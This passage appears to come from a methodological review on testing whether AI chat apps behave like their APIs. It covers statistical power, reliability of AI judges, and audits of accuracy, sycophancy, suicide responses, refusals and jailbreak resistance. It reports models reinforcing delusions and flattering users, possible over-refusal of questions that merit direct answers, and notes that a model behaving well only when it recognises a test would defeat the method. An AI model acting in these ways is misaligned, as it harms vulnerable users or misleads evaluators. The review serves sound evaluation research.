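| Llama, correct advice against no retraining | −2.2 | −8.6 to +4.2 | ±8.6 |

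Neither change is statistically significant. Kaplan could rule out a 5-point change in Qwen's answers, but an 8-point fall remained quite possible for Llama, so the failure to detect a change there is very weak evidence that Llama's answers stayed the same.

At the 75% dose, Qwen was indistinguishable from the version trained on correct advice when reasoning was on, but the same weights scored 30 points lower when it was off. In a further experiment, allowing just 256 tokens of reasoning, which is a few sentences and often unfinished, cut the gap from 21 points to 5. Direct readings of the model's internal state showed that it had moved about 70% of the way to the fully harmful version. The answers with reasoning on did not clearly change until the dose reached 90%. Kaplan therefore recommends testing with reasoning on and off. Lowering a product's default reasoning effort, as Anthropic did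 in Claude Code, could expose a change in the weights that earlier waves of testing had missed.

The evidence comes from two small open models with 8 and 9 billion parameters. Kaplan induced the drift deliberately and did not test closed models or real provider updates. Most doses had a single training run, and the ±5-point reference for "no effect" was a planning figure, not a bound fixed before the measurements. Two judge models also rated the questions 6 out of 7 for how likely they were to come from a test, and the method would fail on a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test. It is not yet known whether reasoning masks drift as thoroughly in a large commercial model.

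Most of the procedure carries over to a commercial product. Outsiders can't retrain the model to create a known dose, but they can imitate one. The invented team could replace a tenth of its stored API answers with answers from a much weaker model, calculate how much this should lower the score, and check that its analysis finds a drop of about that size.

### How small a difference a test can detect

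Suppose the team compares the app with the API in one wave, averaging each item's repeats before it takes the item-by-item differences. The standard error, roughly the typical distance between the average difference and the true one, is

√((t² + 2s²/R) / I)

where I is the number of items and R the number of repeats. The variance between repeats of the same item is s². Averaging R repeats divides it by R, and the 2 appears because both surfaces have this noise. The other variance, t², describes how the true difference varies from item to item, since the app may really do better on some items and the API on others. Miller gives a more general version in which the two systems can have different amounts of noise and different numbers of repeats.

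For pass/fail scores, s² is p(1 − p), so items that the assistant passes 90% of the time have s² = 0.09. The invented team assumes this value and t² = 0.02. With 80 items and 5 repeats:

2 × 0.09 / 5 = 0.036

(0.02 + 0.036) / 80 = 0.0007

√0.0007 ≈ 0.0265, or 2.65 points

A true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors for a test with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The 2.8 is 1.96, for the false-alarm limit, plus 0.84, for the 80% power. The smallest difference the test can detect this reliably is about 7.4 points.

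| Items | Repeats | Answers per surface | Smallest detectable difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80 | 1 | 80 | 14.0 points |
| 80 | 5 | 400 | 7.4 points |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 6.3 points |
| 80 | 20 | 1,600 | 5.3 points |
| 320 | 5 | 1,600 | 3.7 points |

Quadrupling the number of items halves the smallest detectable difference, while quadrupling the repeats reduces it by less than a third. Repeats don't affect t², so even unlimited repeats of 80 items would leave the smallest detectable difference at 4.4 points. With a total of 400 answers, asking 400 items once would detect a smaller difference than asking 80 items five times. But the team still needs some repeats to estimate s², and 400 good items take a long time to write.

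These numbers also affect whether the team can claim that "the app behaves like the API". With a 5-point margin, the claim is supported only if the whole 90% interval lies within 5 points of zero. The interval extends 4.4 points either side of the measured difference, so that difference has to be within about 0.6 points of zero. Even if the true average difference were exactly zero, this would happen only about 20% of the time with 80 items, compared with about 97% with 320. A team with 80 items should widen its margin or accept that it probably won't be able to support the claim.

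Whether t² belongs in the formula depends on the claim. Sida Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates prediction noise, which comes from variation in the model's answers, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. A team that cares only about its 80 items can ignore data noise and drop t², which lowers the detectable difference to 5.9 points. It can then claim a difference only on those items, though most readers will want to know about questions of that kind in general.

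The formula also assumes pairing, meaning that both surfaces answer the same items. Pairing helps because a hard item is usually hard on both surfaces, so its difficulty cancels in the subtraction. Wang illustrates this with HumanEval, a coding test of 164 questions. When two models' overall scores are compared as if they had answered different questions, the smallest detectable gap is about 11 points. Pairing the questions lowers this to 8, and pairing them and averaging many repeats lowers it to between 2 and 4.

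Cicek and colleagues' data show the same benefit. Their 3.5-point rise in accuracy was clearly significant (t = 3.70) because they compared the same hypotheses in both years, and the two years' scores had a correlation of 0.77. At that correlation, pairing roughly halves the standard error. Two separate samples of 719 hypotheses would have given a t of about 1.8, which is too low for significance.

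The team also uses the pilot to estimate s² and t². The spread of repeats within each item gives s², and subtracting 2s²/R from the variance of the measured item differences gives t². Figures borrowed from another test can be very misleading. For example, when Żatuchin looked at the number of brands that models recommend, one or two repeats were enough to distinguish reliably between 250 different questions. For five versions of a single gift question, even five repeats gave very low reliability, because the differences between versions were small compared with chance variation.

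### Answers that are not independent

The 400 app answers in a wave aren't independent, because they come in groups of five from the same item, which statisticians call clustering. If an item suits the app unusually well, all five of its answers will reflect that. The formula accounts for clustering by averaging within each item first. Treating every answer as a separate observation usually gives too small an error.

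Items can form clusters too. Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic models' results with and without allowing for clustering. On MGSM, which contains the same maths questions in several languages, allowing for it raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34.

If the invented team filled its 80 places with 16 questions in five wordings each, and the differences for wordings of the same question had a correlation of 0.5, the variance would be 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 times as large. The smallest detectable difference would rise from 7.4 to about 12.8 points. The team can calculate the error correctly by first averaging over each question's wordings. Alternatively, it can do as Kaplan did, drawing whole questions at random with all their wordings, repeating this 10,000 times, and recording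 how much the result varies.

Repeats can also share a fault. If all five reach the same misconfigured server, they will agree closely and s² will be too small. The 12 waves reuse the same 80 items, so they don't provide 960 independent items.

### Errors and changes in the judge

Random judge errors add noise and shrink the measured differences. If a judge wrongly fails 10% of good answers and wrongly passes 10% of bad ones, a true gap of 10 points between surfaces will appear as 8. Kaplan's judge for medical advice recognised only 77% of known harmful answers. It labelled 54% of the most harmful version's answers as harmful with reasoning off, so the true figure was probably closer to 70%.

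Published figures for how often AI judges repeat their own verdicts vary widely. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), Qwen 3 was the most reliable judge on MT-Bench, a set of conversations for comparing chatbots, but it gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of cases. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports a repeatability score of 0.992 for a Qwen 3 model on the same benchmark, where 1 is perfect. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that the temperature and the wording of the judge's instructions can both change its verdicts, so a team should measure its own judge's consistency by having it score a sample of answers twice.

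A judge can be repeatable and still be biased. The Qwen model that scored 0.992 changed its verdict on 19% of MT-Bench items when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers, and on 37% of items in a harder set. Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly less repeatable on MT-Bench but changed its verdict on 4% of those items and 2% of the harder set. Scoring each answer separately avoids this order bias.

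A stable bias mostly cancels when one judge scores both sides of a comparison. Kaplan uses this to argue that a judge need not be more capable than the model it scores, as long as it can recognise the behaviour in question. The bias doesn't cancel if it affects one product more than the other. If a judge scores answers with headings and citations higher, and the app adds them while the API doesn't, the app will score higher for the same content. The team can test for this by stripping the formatting from a sample of answers and scoring them again.

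Changing the judge partway through is riskier. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, a judge agreed with itself 86% of the time, but different judges agreed with each other only 76% of the time. In Kaplan's September study, Claude Opus 5 ranked the conditions in the same order as the main judge, Claude Sonnet 5, but scored them 0.36 points lower on a seven-point scale. A team that switched from Sonnet 5 to Opus 5 would see scores drop even if the assistant hadn't changed.

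A provider can cause the same problem by updating the judge without notice. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes having the judge regularly rescore a set of anchors, which are fixed answers with fixed human labels, throughout the monitoring. Changes in the assistant can't affect the anchors, so if their scores move, the judge has changed.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), which draws on 14,882 judge calls, found that a new version of a judge model can shift all scores up or down, rank the answers differently, or lose the ability to tell them apart, and that these changes can occur separately. Adding or subtracting a constant corrects only a uniform shift. If the ranking has changed, the team has to score the old answers again with the new judge. If the new judge can no longer tell good answers from bad ones, the team should not use its scores.

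The invented team can avoid most of this by using an open-weight judge on its own machine and storing every answer. After wave 12, it can rescore all 14,400 answers in one batch, in random order and without surface or week labels. The team would then use its weekly scores only as early warnings and base the final comparison on a single version of the judge.

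## Putting the same questions to the app and the API

The way a team collects answers can create a gap between the app and the API. If the app searches the web while the API has no search tool, or if a script misses the end of long replies in the app, the scores will differ even when both use the same model. Most of the procedure below comes from the Stanford audit by Wang and colleagues, which ran nine tests on seven app models and their API counterparts between March and May 2026.

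### Preparing the models and accounts

The team first looks for the API name closest to the model in the app's menu. OpenAI sometimes supplies this match. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Chat*, the API model of that name points to the GPT-5.3 Instant snapshot that ChatGPT currently uses, and Wang and colleagues relied on this match. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, they used a snapshot dated 5 March 2026. Gemini 3 Flash had one API name but two entries in the app's menu, so they matched "Fast" to the API's low thinking level and "Thinking" to its high one.

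Names like these don't last long. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 Chat* already lists the previous one as deprecated. An official match also doesn't guarantee the same behaviour. Kirgis and colleagues used two API names that OpenAI had described as matching ChatGPT, and found that GPT-4o suggested outside help about 40 times as often in the app as through the API.

Some products have no public API equivalent, and the invented team's office tool may be one of them. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) tests Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, using only the ability to send it questions. It compares Rufus's answers to prompts in different English dialects, so it needs no other product as a baseline. The invented team can still compare its office tool with the app, but it shouldn't assume that the two use the same model.

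API requests should go straight to the company that makes the model. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026) asked assistants to rate the scientific credibility of claims from 0 to 100. They began with OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, but dropped it when the ratings differed by up to 10 points from those they got through the companies' own APIs. The research group Epoch AI similarly found that the choice of API provider causes the widest swings in test results, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. Kirgis and colleagues sent their API requests through OpenRouter, which may have caused part of the gap they found.

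To test the app, the team opens several new accounts on the same plan, because the plan can determine which model answers. Wang and colleagues had five ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, three Claude Pro accounts and three Google AI Pro accounts, and rotated the five repeats among them so that one odd account could not affect every repeat. The plans aren't equivalent across companies, so readers can't use the audit to judge whether ChatGPT is better than Claude. The audit also doesn't cover free users.

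The team then turns off memory, chat history, custom instructions, web search and other tools, since a plain API request includes none of them. Wang and colleagues couldn't turn off Gemini's search, so they began every Gemini prompt, in both the app and the API, with a request not to use it. A model may search anyway, so the answers are worth checking for citations.

A team that wants to know what ordinary users receive should leave the tools at their default settings and record which ones the assistant used. The resulting gap between the app and the API will reflect the product more accurately but be harder to explain.

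### Sending the prompts and saving the answers

Each repeat gets a new browser profile, without cookies from earlier visits, and each item gets a new chat. Otherwise the answer to question 40 may depend on the 39 before it. The Stanford paper is inconsistent on this point. In its main description, every question gets a fresh chat, but in a later passage all 200 questions of one test run through a single session, with the earlier ones still in the history. The discrepancy matters little for that test, because a separate run with fresh chats gave almost the same app scores (83.1% instead of 84.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and 93.7% instead of 93.9% for GPT-5.3 Instant).

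The software should select the model again before every prompt. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, compared the apps and APIs of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. They finished one set of questions on 4 May, and the next day OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default from GPT-5.3 Instant to GPT-5.5 Instant. Klem and Peters noticed and set their software to choose GPT-5.3 by name for the second set. If they had kept using the default, half of their ChatGPT comparison would have been between one model in the app and a different one on the API.

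Once every surface is ready, the prompts go out within seconds of each other so that changes over time don't affect the comparison. How the text is entered also matters. One app in the Stanford audit turned long pasted prompts into file attachments, so the audit's software typed them instead.

Testers also need a rule for rate limits. Wang and colleagues paused for two hours whenever an app reported that they had reached one. The pause reduces the load on the provider's servers and keeps answers from a fallback model out of the data.

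The software also has to detect when an answer is finished. The Stanford software checked the page twice a second and waited for two separate signs that the model had stopped writing. If no answer appeared within 90 seconds, it refreshed the page, and after ten minutes without a complete answer, it started again in a new chat. It recorded refusals without retrying them, because asking again until the assistant complied would have removed them from the results.

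API tests need equally careful records. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) is a good example. The researchers recorded the temperature, the length limit, the number of retries for failed requests, and the version name returned with each reply. They also noted that they had left reasoning at each provider's default.

The team should save the app's entire page and extract the answer later. If the extraction code has a bug, the team can fix it and rerun it on the saved pages. Extraction removes buttons, citation markers and duplicated text, leaving plain text like the API's.

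All the answers then go through one scoring program, which the team still has to check for errors that favour the app or the API. Klem and Peters used GPT-4o to judge whether replies accepted the user's framing of a conflict. It flagged 53% of a sample, while two human readers flagged 31% and 36%. In the Stanford audit, a person reviewed 1,280 answers and agreed with the software on 98.7% of them. But almost all of these were answers the software had marked wrong or could not read, so the review would have caught few wrong answers that the software had marked right.

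Refusals should have their own category. The Stanford scoring left them out of the accuracy figures, which made little difference because over 99.9% of the answers were scorable. In other tests, refusals are the main result. Scarso and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 to rate the credibility of an ethnonationalist claim about migration. It refused all 15 times on the web and answered "25" every time through the API, so excluding refusals would have left no web ratings to compare with the API ratings.

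### Three ways to collect answers from an app

Collecting answers through an API takes a short script. For an app, a team can copy the text by hand, write software that operates a browser, or recruit people to ask the questions from their own accounts.

| Method | Cost | What it captures | How it tends to fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copying by hand | Hours of work for every batch | The real app, on the team's accounts | Small samples and copying mistakes |
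| Browser automation | Programming and regular repairs, then little per answer | The real app, on the team's accounts | Redesigned pages, bot detection, badly extracted text |
| Recruited users | Recruitment, payment and care with private data | Real accounts, with their plans and histories | Few repeats per person, unusual volunteers |

In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, research assistants pasted messages by hand between the simulated user and ChatGPT for 28 conversations of 20 turns each, and graded each reply as they went. They could notice things a script would miss, such as a conversation changing suddenly after the seventh turn, but 14 conversations per model is a small sample. Scarso and colleagues also worked by hand, using two accounts per assistant in different browsers and keeping screenshots.

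Copying is probably the best choice for a short one-off check, but it would be too slow for the invented example. At two minutes an answer, the 400 app answers in each wave would take more than 13 hours, and the office tool would take just as long.

Automation makes large samples possible. Klem and Peters collected 36,000 app answers in under three weeks with software they call SycoUI, which stores each answer as it arrives and can resume after an interruption. The Stanford audit collected about 51,000. But any fault in the software affects only the app's results. For example, the app loses marks if the script reads the page before the last line appears. Providers may also forbid automation in their terms of service.

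In a field evaluation, recruited users ask the questions. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) recruited 800 people for *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*. The method suits questions about personalisation, but repeating items takes many people. If each person asked ten questions, the invented team would need 40 people per wave for the app alone. Repeats of an item would usually come from different people, so the spread between repeats would include differences between accounts as well as chance.

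I would automate the invented team's weekly waves and have a person read the saved pages from a small random sample each week to check whether the extracted text is complete.

### What the Stanford audit found

Six of the nine tests measure general ability, and the other three cover stereotyping, expert knowledge and flattery. The flattery test, AITA, uses disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. An assistant fails a dispute if it sides with both narrators. The five repeats on both the app and the API produced about 102,000 answers.

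| Test | API score (%) | App score (%) | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AITA (siding with whoever is asking) | 79.1 | 67.2 | 11.9 |
| WinoGrande (which of two options fits a blank) | 93.8 | 88.5 | 5.3 |
| AA-Omniscience (expert facts) | 49.9 | 46.0 | 3.9 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 92.0 | 89.1 | 2.9 |
| BBQ (stereotypes) | 93.3 | 91.1 | 2.2 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 98.7 | 97.0 | 1.7 |
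| MMLU (academic subjects) | 94.7 | 93.2 | 1.5 |
| HellaSwag (finishing a scene sensibly) | 94.4 | 93.5 | 0.9 |
| ARC (school science) | 99.0 | 98.6 | 0.4 |

The API led by an average of 3.4 points, with a 95% interval of 1.2 to 5.6. The interval is wide because the tests differ so much. A second calculation, which treated these nine tests as the only ones of interest, gave a lead of 3.2 points and a much narrower interval of 2.8 to 3.6. The wider interval is the appropriate one for generalising to other tests.

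The average also mixes right answers with resistance to flattery. Without AITA, the gap on the other eight tests is about 2.3 points.

All seven models did worse overall in the app than through the API, by between 1.9 points (Gemini 3 Flash Thinking) and 4.6 points (GPT-5.4 Thinking). Of the 63 combinations of model and test, 42 had a statistically clear gap. The largest was 28.4 points, for Claude Haiku 4.5 on AITA, where it passed on 72.6% of the disputes through the API and 44.2% in the app. Scores were higher in the app for seven combinations, but only two of these gaps were statistically clear, both for GPT-5.3 Instant, which scored 3.0 points higher on HellaSwag and 2.5 points higher on BBQ.

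Answers from the apps were also less consistent. Test-retest agreement averaged 96.9% on the API and 94.8% in the apps, a difference of 2.1 points (1.8 to 2.4). This finding partly overlaps with the drop in accuracy, because a model that goes from nearly always passing an item to usually passing it loses both accuracy and agreement.

The order of the models changed too. Wang and colleagues ranked the seven models by API score and by app score on each test and calculated the rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orders are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The mean correlation across the tests was 0.52. It was 0.96 on AA-Omniscience, where scores ranged from about 12% to 63%, and 0.11 on MMLU, where all scores were between about 92% and 96%. When scores are that close, chance alone can reorder the models, and the paper doesn't compare two sets of API answers as a baseline.

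One of its examples of a reversal rests on a very small difference. On WinoGrande, Claude Sonnet 4.6 led Haiku by 5.1 points through the API, but Haiku led by 0.7 points in the app, which is less than one question out of 133. A reversal on BBQ is more convincing. GPT-5.4 Thinking beat GPT-5.3 Instant by 1.3 points through the API and lost to it by 3.1 points in the app.

### Trying to imitate the app through the API

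If changing a few API settings could reproduce the app, nobody would need to automate a browser. Wang and colleagues tried two ways of reproducing the app through the API.

They first tested the system prompt by adding publicly circulating versions of the companies' hidden instructions to the API requests for five of the seven models. Agreement between repeats fell from 97.2% to 95.4%, which was no longer clearly different from the apps' 94.8%. The instructions may therefore explain much of the apps' inconsistency. Adding them did not make the scores match, however, as these six combinations show.

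| Model and test | Plain API (%) | API with system prompt (%) | App (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast, WinoGrande | 97.0 | 92.2 | 92.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking, AITA | 84.8 | 73.4 | 75.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast, AITA | 85.8 | 55.9 | 66.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, AITA | 79.2 | 88.0 | 68.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant, HellaSwag | 88.3 | 63.0 | 91.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking, WinoGrande | 94.0 | 92.6 | 75.0 |

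In the first two combinations, the system prompt closed nearly all of the gap. It overshot for Gemini on AITA, moved Opus in the wrong direction, and turned a small gap for GPT-5.3 on HellaSwag into a very large one. Of the 45 combinations, 22 still had a clear gap.

The paper gives the average size of the gap, ignoring its direction, as 6.5 points before adding the system prompt and 6.4 after. But its figures for the 45 combinations average about 3.8 before and 4.2 after. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, though the larger numbers may come from averaging run by run, which would add noise to each gap. On either calculation, the system prompts made almost no difference to the average. The circulated prompts may be incomplete or out of date, so the real ones might narrow the gap more.

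Wang and colleagues also varied the sampling and reasoning settings. On BBQ and HellaSwag, they tried three temperatures for each of four models and two values of top-p, a setting that stops a model from picking the least likely words. No model's accuracy changed by more than 1.6 points, and none of the changes was statistically clear. Switching between low, medium and high reasoning had a clear effect in only one of eight cases, GPT-5.4 on HellaSwag, where accuracy varied by 2.2 points.

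Klem and Peters reached the same conclusion about temperature on a larger sample. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sided with both narrators in 22.1% of disputes through the API at its default temperature, 22.0% through the API at a temperature of zero, and 38.3% in the app. Setting the temperature to zero raised DeepSeek's API figure from 82.3% to 88.9%, further from the app's 43.0%.

Temperature therefore probably doesn't explain most of the gap. I am less sure about reasoning, because the Stanford experiment compared different amounts of reasoning but didn't directly compare reasoning with none. It also changed only one setting at a time and left out AITA and WinoGrande, the two tests with the largest gaps. Other figures in the paper suggest that turning reasoning off matters. Through the API, GPT-5.4 scored 94.0% on WinoGrande with reasoning on and 85.4% with it off, while the app scored 75.0%. If the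 app sometimes skipped reasoning, that could explain up to about half of the WinoGrande gap.

### How well the findings hold up

Wang and colleagues could not confirm that an app and its matching API name used the same weights, which they call a central limitation. OpenAI later ran two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol under one name in August, which shows how easily the weights can differ. In the audit, the app and API scores differed by 2.4 points for GPT-5.3 Instant, the best-documented match. The gap was largest of the seven for GPT-5.4 Thinking, which was matched to a dated snapshot. This is what one would expect if different weights caused some of the gap, but two models are too few to make much of it. Most testers want to know what the app will do, and the audit does establish that a score from the closest API name is a poor guide to that.

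The accounts may have differed as well. To check, Wang and colleagues ran BBQ on three accounts per provider. The Claude and Gemini accounts gave nearly identical scores, but the three ChatGPT accounts scored 93.9%, 90.7% and 93.8%. They treat this as no reliable difference (p = 0.08). With 600 answers per account, though, the test could easily have missed a real difference of 3 points, which is about the size of the average gap between app and API.

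The 19-point WinoGrande gap for GPT-5.4 Thinking looks especially odd. Its published standard error, based on how much the gap varied between the five runs, is 4.9 points. If the answers had varied independently at the rate implied by the test-retest figures, the standard error would have been about 1.4 points. Some runs were evidently much worse than others. An account might have received a different model for a whole run, or a page might have loaded wrongly. Rereading the saved pages run by run might show which happened. This combination of model and benchmark contributes only 0.3 points to the overall 3.4.

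It has much more influence on the paper's most quotable claim, that moving from API to app can lower performance as much as going back a full model version. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the average gap between API and app was 5.0 points. Between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 on the API, the average difference was 4.5 points. The 5.0 is an ordinary average, in which gains and losses could cancel, while the 4.5 averages the size of each difference regardless of direction. All nine of the app's gaps had the same sign, so ignoring direction would still give 5.0.

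The app gap is larger than the version difference only when WinoGrande is included. Without it, the app gap falls to 3.3 points and the version difference to about 4. The version comparison also used GPT-5.4 with reasoning off, and this newer model scored lower than GPT-5.3 on eight of the nine tests, with an average score 1.3 points lower. Going back a version would therefore have raised most of the scores, which makes it an odd way to measure damage. The figures support only the claim that the two kinds of difference were roughly similar in size for one pair of models.

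Seeing whether another team finds the same gaps is a better check on the audit. Klem and Peters ran the same kind of flattery test with 1,000 pairs of posts, compared with 100 in the Stanford audit, and both studies collected data in May 2026. Three models appear in both studies. The figures below are the percentage of disputes in which the assistant sided with both narrators, so lower is better.

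| Model | Wang and colleagues, API | Wang and colleagues, app | Klem and Peters, API | Klem and Peters, app |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.0 | 33.8 | 22.1 | 38.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, fast mode | 14.2 | 33.2 | 11.1 | 20.9 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 32.4 | 29.4 | 20.4 | 44.6 |

For Claude and Gemini, both studies found more flattery in the app. For GPT-5.3, one found 3 points less in the app and the other found 24 points more. That gap is too large to be chance, and both studies used the same API name on the same dates. The API results alone differ by 12 points, so the items or the scoring must have mattered. Klem and Peters told the models to give a one-word verdict with no explanation. Wang and colleagues searched the first 150 characters of each reply for a verdict and also accepted the answer that everyone was at fault, which counts as a pass. The Stanford accounts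 were on ChatGPT's Enterprise plan, which might have different instructions from a consumer plan. Finding the cause would require running both sets of prompts on both kinds of account, which nobody has done yet.

Other studies have also found gaps in both directions. In the credibility ratings that Scarso and colleagues collected, Gemini 3 Pro gave the ethnonationalist claim an average of 15 out of 100 through the API and 36 on the web, while GPT-4.1 gave it 35 through the API and 13 on the web. They set the temperature to zero through the API but couldn't on the web, so the conditions were not perfectly matched. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) gave psychological questionnaires to seven models and found lower hostility scores through the API than in the apps. A team therefore can't estimate an app's score by subtracting a standard 3 or 4 points from the API score.

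Finally, most of the Stanford questions don't resemble what people type into a chat app. Each ARC question comes after 25 solved examples and ends with the word "Answer:". A system prompt written for conversation may work badly with this format, which would make the app look worse than its users find it. But the Reddit disputes in AITA are the closest of the nine tests to a message someone might send, and they produced the largest average gap. The invented team could write some of its 80 items both as formatted test questions and as ordinary messages, and check whether the gap between app and API is the same for both.

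## How safety, news and advice differ between products

The Stanford benchmark audit found its largest gap between app and API on the test that most resembled a request for personal advice. Other teams have compared products on similar behaviour, including how assistants answer people who mention suicide, how they respond to delusions, what they refuse and which sources they cite. Apps were usually more guarded than APIs when a question was plainly dangerous. On other questions, the direction of the gap depends on the model, the subject and the date.

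### Questions about suicide

Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Suicide-Related Responses from AI Chatbots through Consumer-Facing Interfaces and APIs*, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama in February and March 2026. They asked 30 questions related to suicide, which clinicians had sorted into five levels of risk, 100 times each in every app and through every API. A language model then classified the 30,000 answers without being told their source. An answer counted as direct if it gave specific information or guidance on the question, and as not direct if it refused, pointed to a crisis service or offered only general safety language.

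| Questions | Direct answers, API (%) | Direct answers, app (%) | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 30 | 77.4 | 62.2 | 15.2 |
| High risk | 80.1 | 48.4 | 31.7 |
| Very high risk | 24.8 | 4.6 | 20.2 |

The overall percentages of direct answers don't measure safety, because some questions, such as a request for national suicide statistics, should probably get a direct answer. The figures for very high risk questions come closer to measuring it, and on those questions the APIs gave direct answers more than five times as often as the apps. If each risk level contained six questions, the average rate of direct answers across the other three levels would be about 94% through the APIs and 86% in the apps. The apps may therefore have been too cautious on some questions that deserved a direct answer.

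The study also reports an odds ratio of 0.09 for the apps. The odds of a direct answer are its probability divided by the probability of any other answer, so this ratio doesn't mean that the apps answered directly a tenth as often as the APIs. The overall percentages give odds of 3.42 for the APIs and 1.65 for the apps, a ratio of about 0.48. The published figure comes from a statistical model that compares answers to the same question. Ratios calculated that way are more extreme than those based on overall percentages when some questions nearly always get a direct answer and others almost never do.

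With 100 repeats, Cantor and colleagues measured very accurately how the assistants answered these 30 questions. Their results are a much weaker guide to suicide-related questions in general, and the result for any one risk level may depend on about six questions. The assistants differed from each other about as much as the app and API did. Averaged over both, the share of direct answers ranged from 64.5% for Grok to 78.1% for Claude. The gap between app and API varied by assistant.

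### Long conversations about delusions

People in distress often keep talking, and testing an assistant with a single question doesn't reveal how it behaves an hour later. Kirgis and colleagues ran their 14 opening messages as 20-turn conversations on ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, in the app and through the API, for a total of 56 conversations. Two research assistants graded each reply for four helpful behaviours, such as pushing back, and four harmful ones, such as flattery, and rated each instance's strength from 1 to 3. The scores below are average totals per turn, with standard errors in brackets.

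| Model and surface | Harmful behaviour | Helpful behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT-4o, API | 12.70 (1.48) | 0.29 (0.07) |
| ChatGPT-4o, app | 7.40 (1.33) | 2.39 (0.72) |
| ChatGPT-5, API | 1.95 (0.65) | 5.05 (0.80) |
| ChatGPT-5, app | 2.26 (0.42) | 3.22 (0.66) |

ChatGPT-4o did worse through the API on both measures, while ChatGPT-5 did slightly worse in the app. The evidence is much stronger for ChatGPT-4o, whose harmful scores differ by 5.3, with a standard error of about 2.0 if the conversations are treated as independent. ChatGPT-5's harmful scores show no detectable difference (0.3, with a standard error of about 0.8). The difference in its helpful scores is suggestive (1.8, with a standard error of about 1.0). Comparing the app and the API on each opening might reduce these standard errors.

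ChatGPT-4o began reinforcing delusions sooner through the API than in the app, but the two had converged by about the fifteenth turn. In the app, all five conversations about conspiracies contained more harmful than helpful behaviour, while three of the five about mania or psychosis contained more helpful than harmful behaviour.

One possible explanation is that ChatGPT-4o did not write all of the app's replies. OpenAI had announced that ChatGPT might send sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to GPT-5 or to a reasoning model, and Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the API did the same. Switching models would fit the app's better results on mania and psychosis, where the user's distress is easier to recognise, but nobody outside OpenAI can check whether it happened.

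The two human graders agreed only modestly. Their scores correlated at 0.41 for individual behaviours and 0.52 for the totals of helpful and harmful behaviour, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They agreed fairly well on suggestions to seek help (0.68) and hardly at all on harmful advice (0.09). The main results were the same using either grader alone or GPT-5 as the judge. The totals are therefore more trustworthy than the scores for rare behaviours.

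The date of the test mattered even more than the grader. The ChatGPT-5 alias went from mostly harmful behaviour in Spiral-Bench's August run to mostly helpful behaviour in October, and GPT-5 graded both sets. If the app behaved the same way in August as in October, an August test would have found the API far worse than the app instead of slightly better. Nobody ran the same test in the app in August, so it is unknown whether the app changed too.

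### Refusals and warnings

Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (*Dual Standards*, 2026) compared moderation, meaning how far an assistant refuses, holds back or adds warnings. In October 2025, they put 100 statements about religion, politics, hate speech, sexuality and other sensitive subjects to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, once through the API and once on the web. Two researchers working together, and two language models working separately, then judged which answer in each pair was more moderated or whether the two were tied. The researchers could not settle a few pairs.

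| Judge | Gemini, web more | Gemini, API more | ChatGPT, web more | ChatGPT, API more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two researchers | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 9 | 18 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 | 6 | 78 | 5 |

All three judges found more moderation on the web for both assistants, but most of these differences could be due to chance. If the surfaces were equally cautious, a split at least as uneven as GPT-4o's 18 to 9 would occur about 12% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 18 to 13 would occur almost half the time. Only Claude found a clear difference, and its verdicts on ChatGPT matched the researchers' in 14% of cases. A separate classifier, which labelled each answer on its own, found more moderation on the web for ChatGPT (86% against 26%) but less for Gemini (78% against 89%).

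GPT-4o judged the web answer more moderated in 18% of pairs, though the paper's abstract says web answers "are moderated 18% of the time". Lipphardt and colleagues collected only one answer per surface, so they can't compare the gap with ordinary variation between repeats. They also didn't test harmless statements, and ChatGPT may add more caveats to everything it writes on the web, where its answers were about twice as long as its API answers. The study gives some evidence that ChatGPT was more cautious on the web, but very little evidence that Gemini was.

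*Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026), a Canadian study, tested how well assistants withstand sustained attempts to obtain harmful content. It used conversations in English and French, based on categories of harm in a bill before parliament. The audit covered the consumer apps of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI, and the APIs of the first three, since Meta AI had no public API at the time. Companies differed greatly in how well their models resisted, and the protection added by their apps ranged from substantial to almost none. Claude resisted well in both the app and the API, so its app had little to add.

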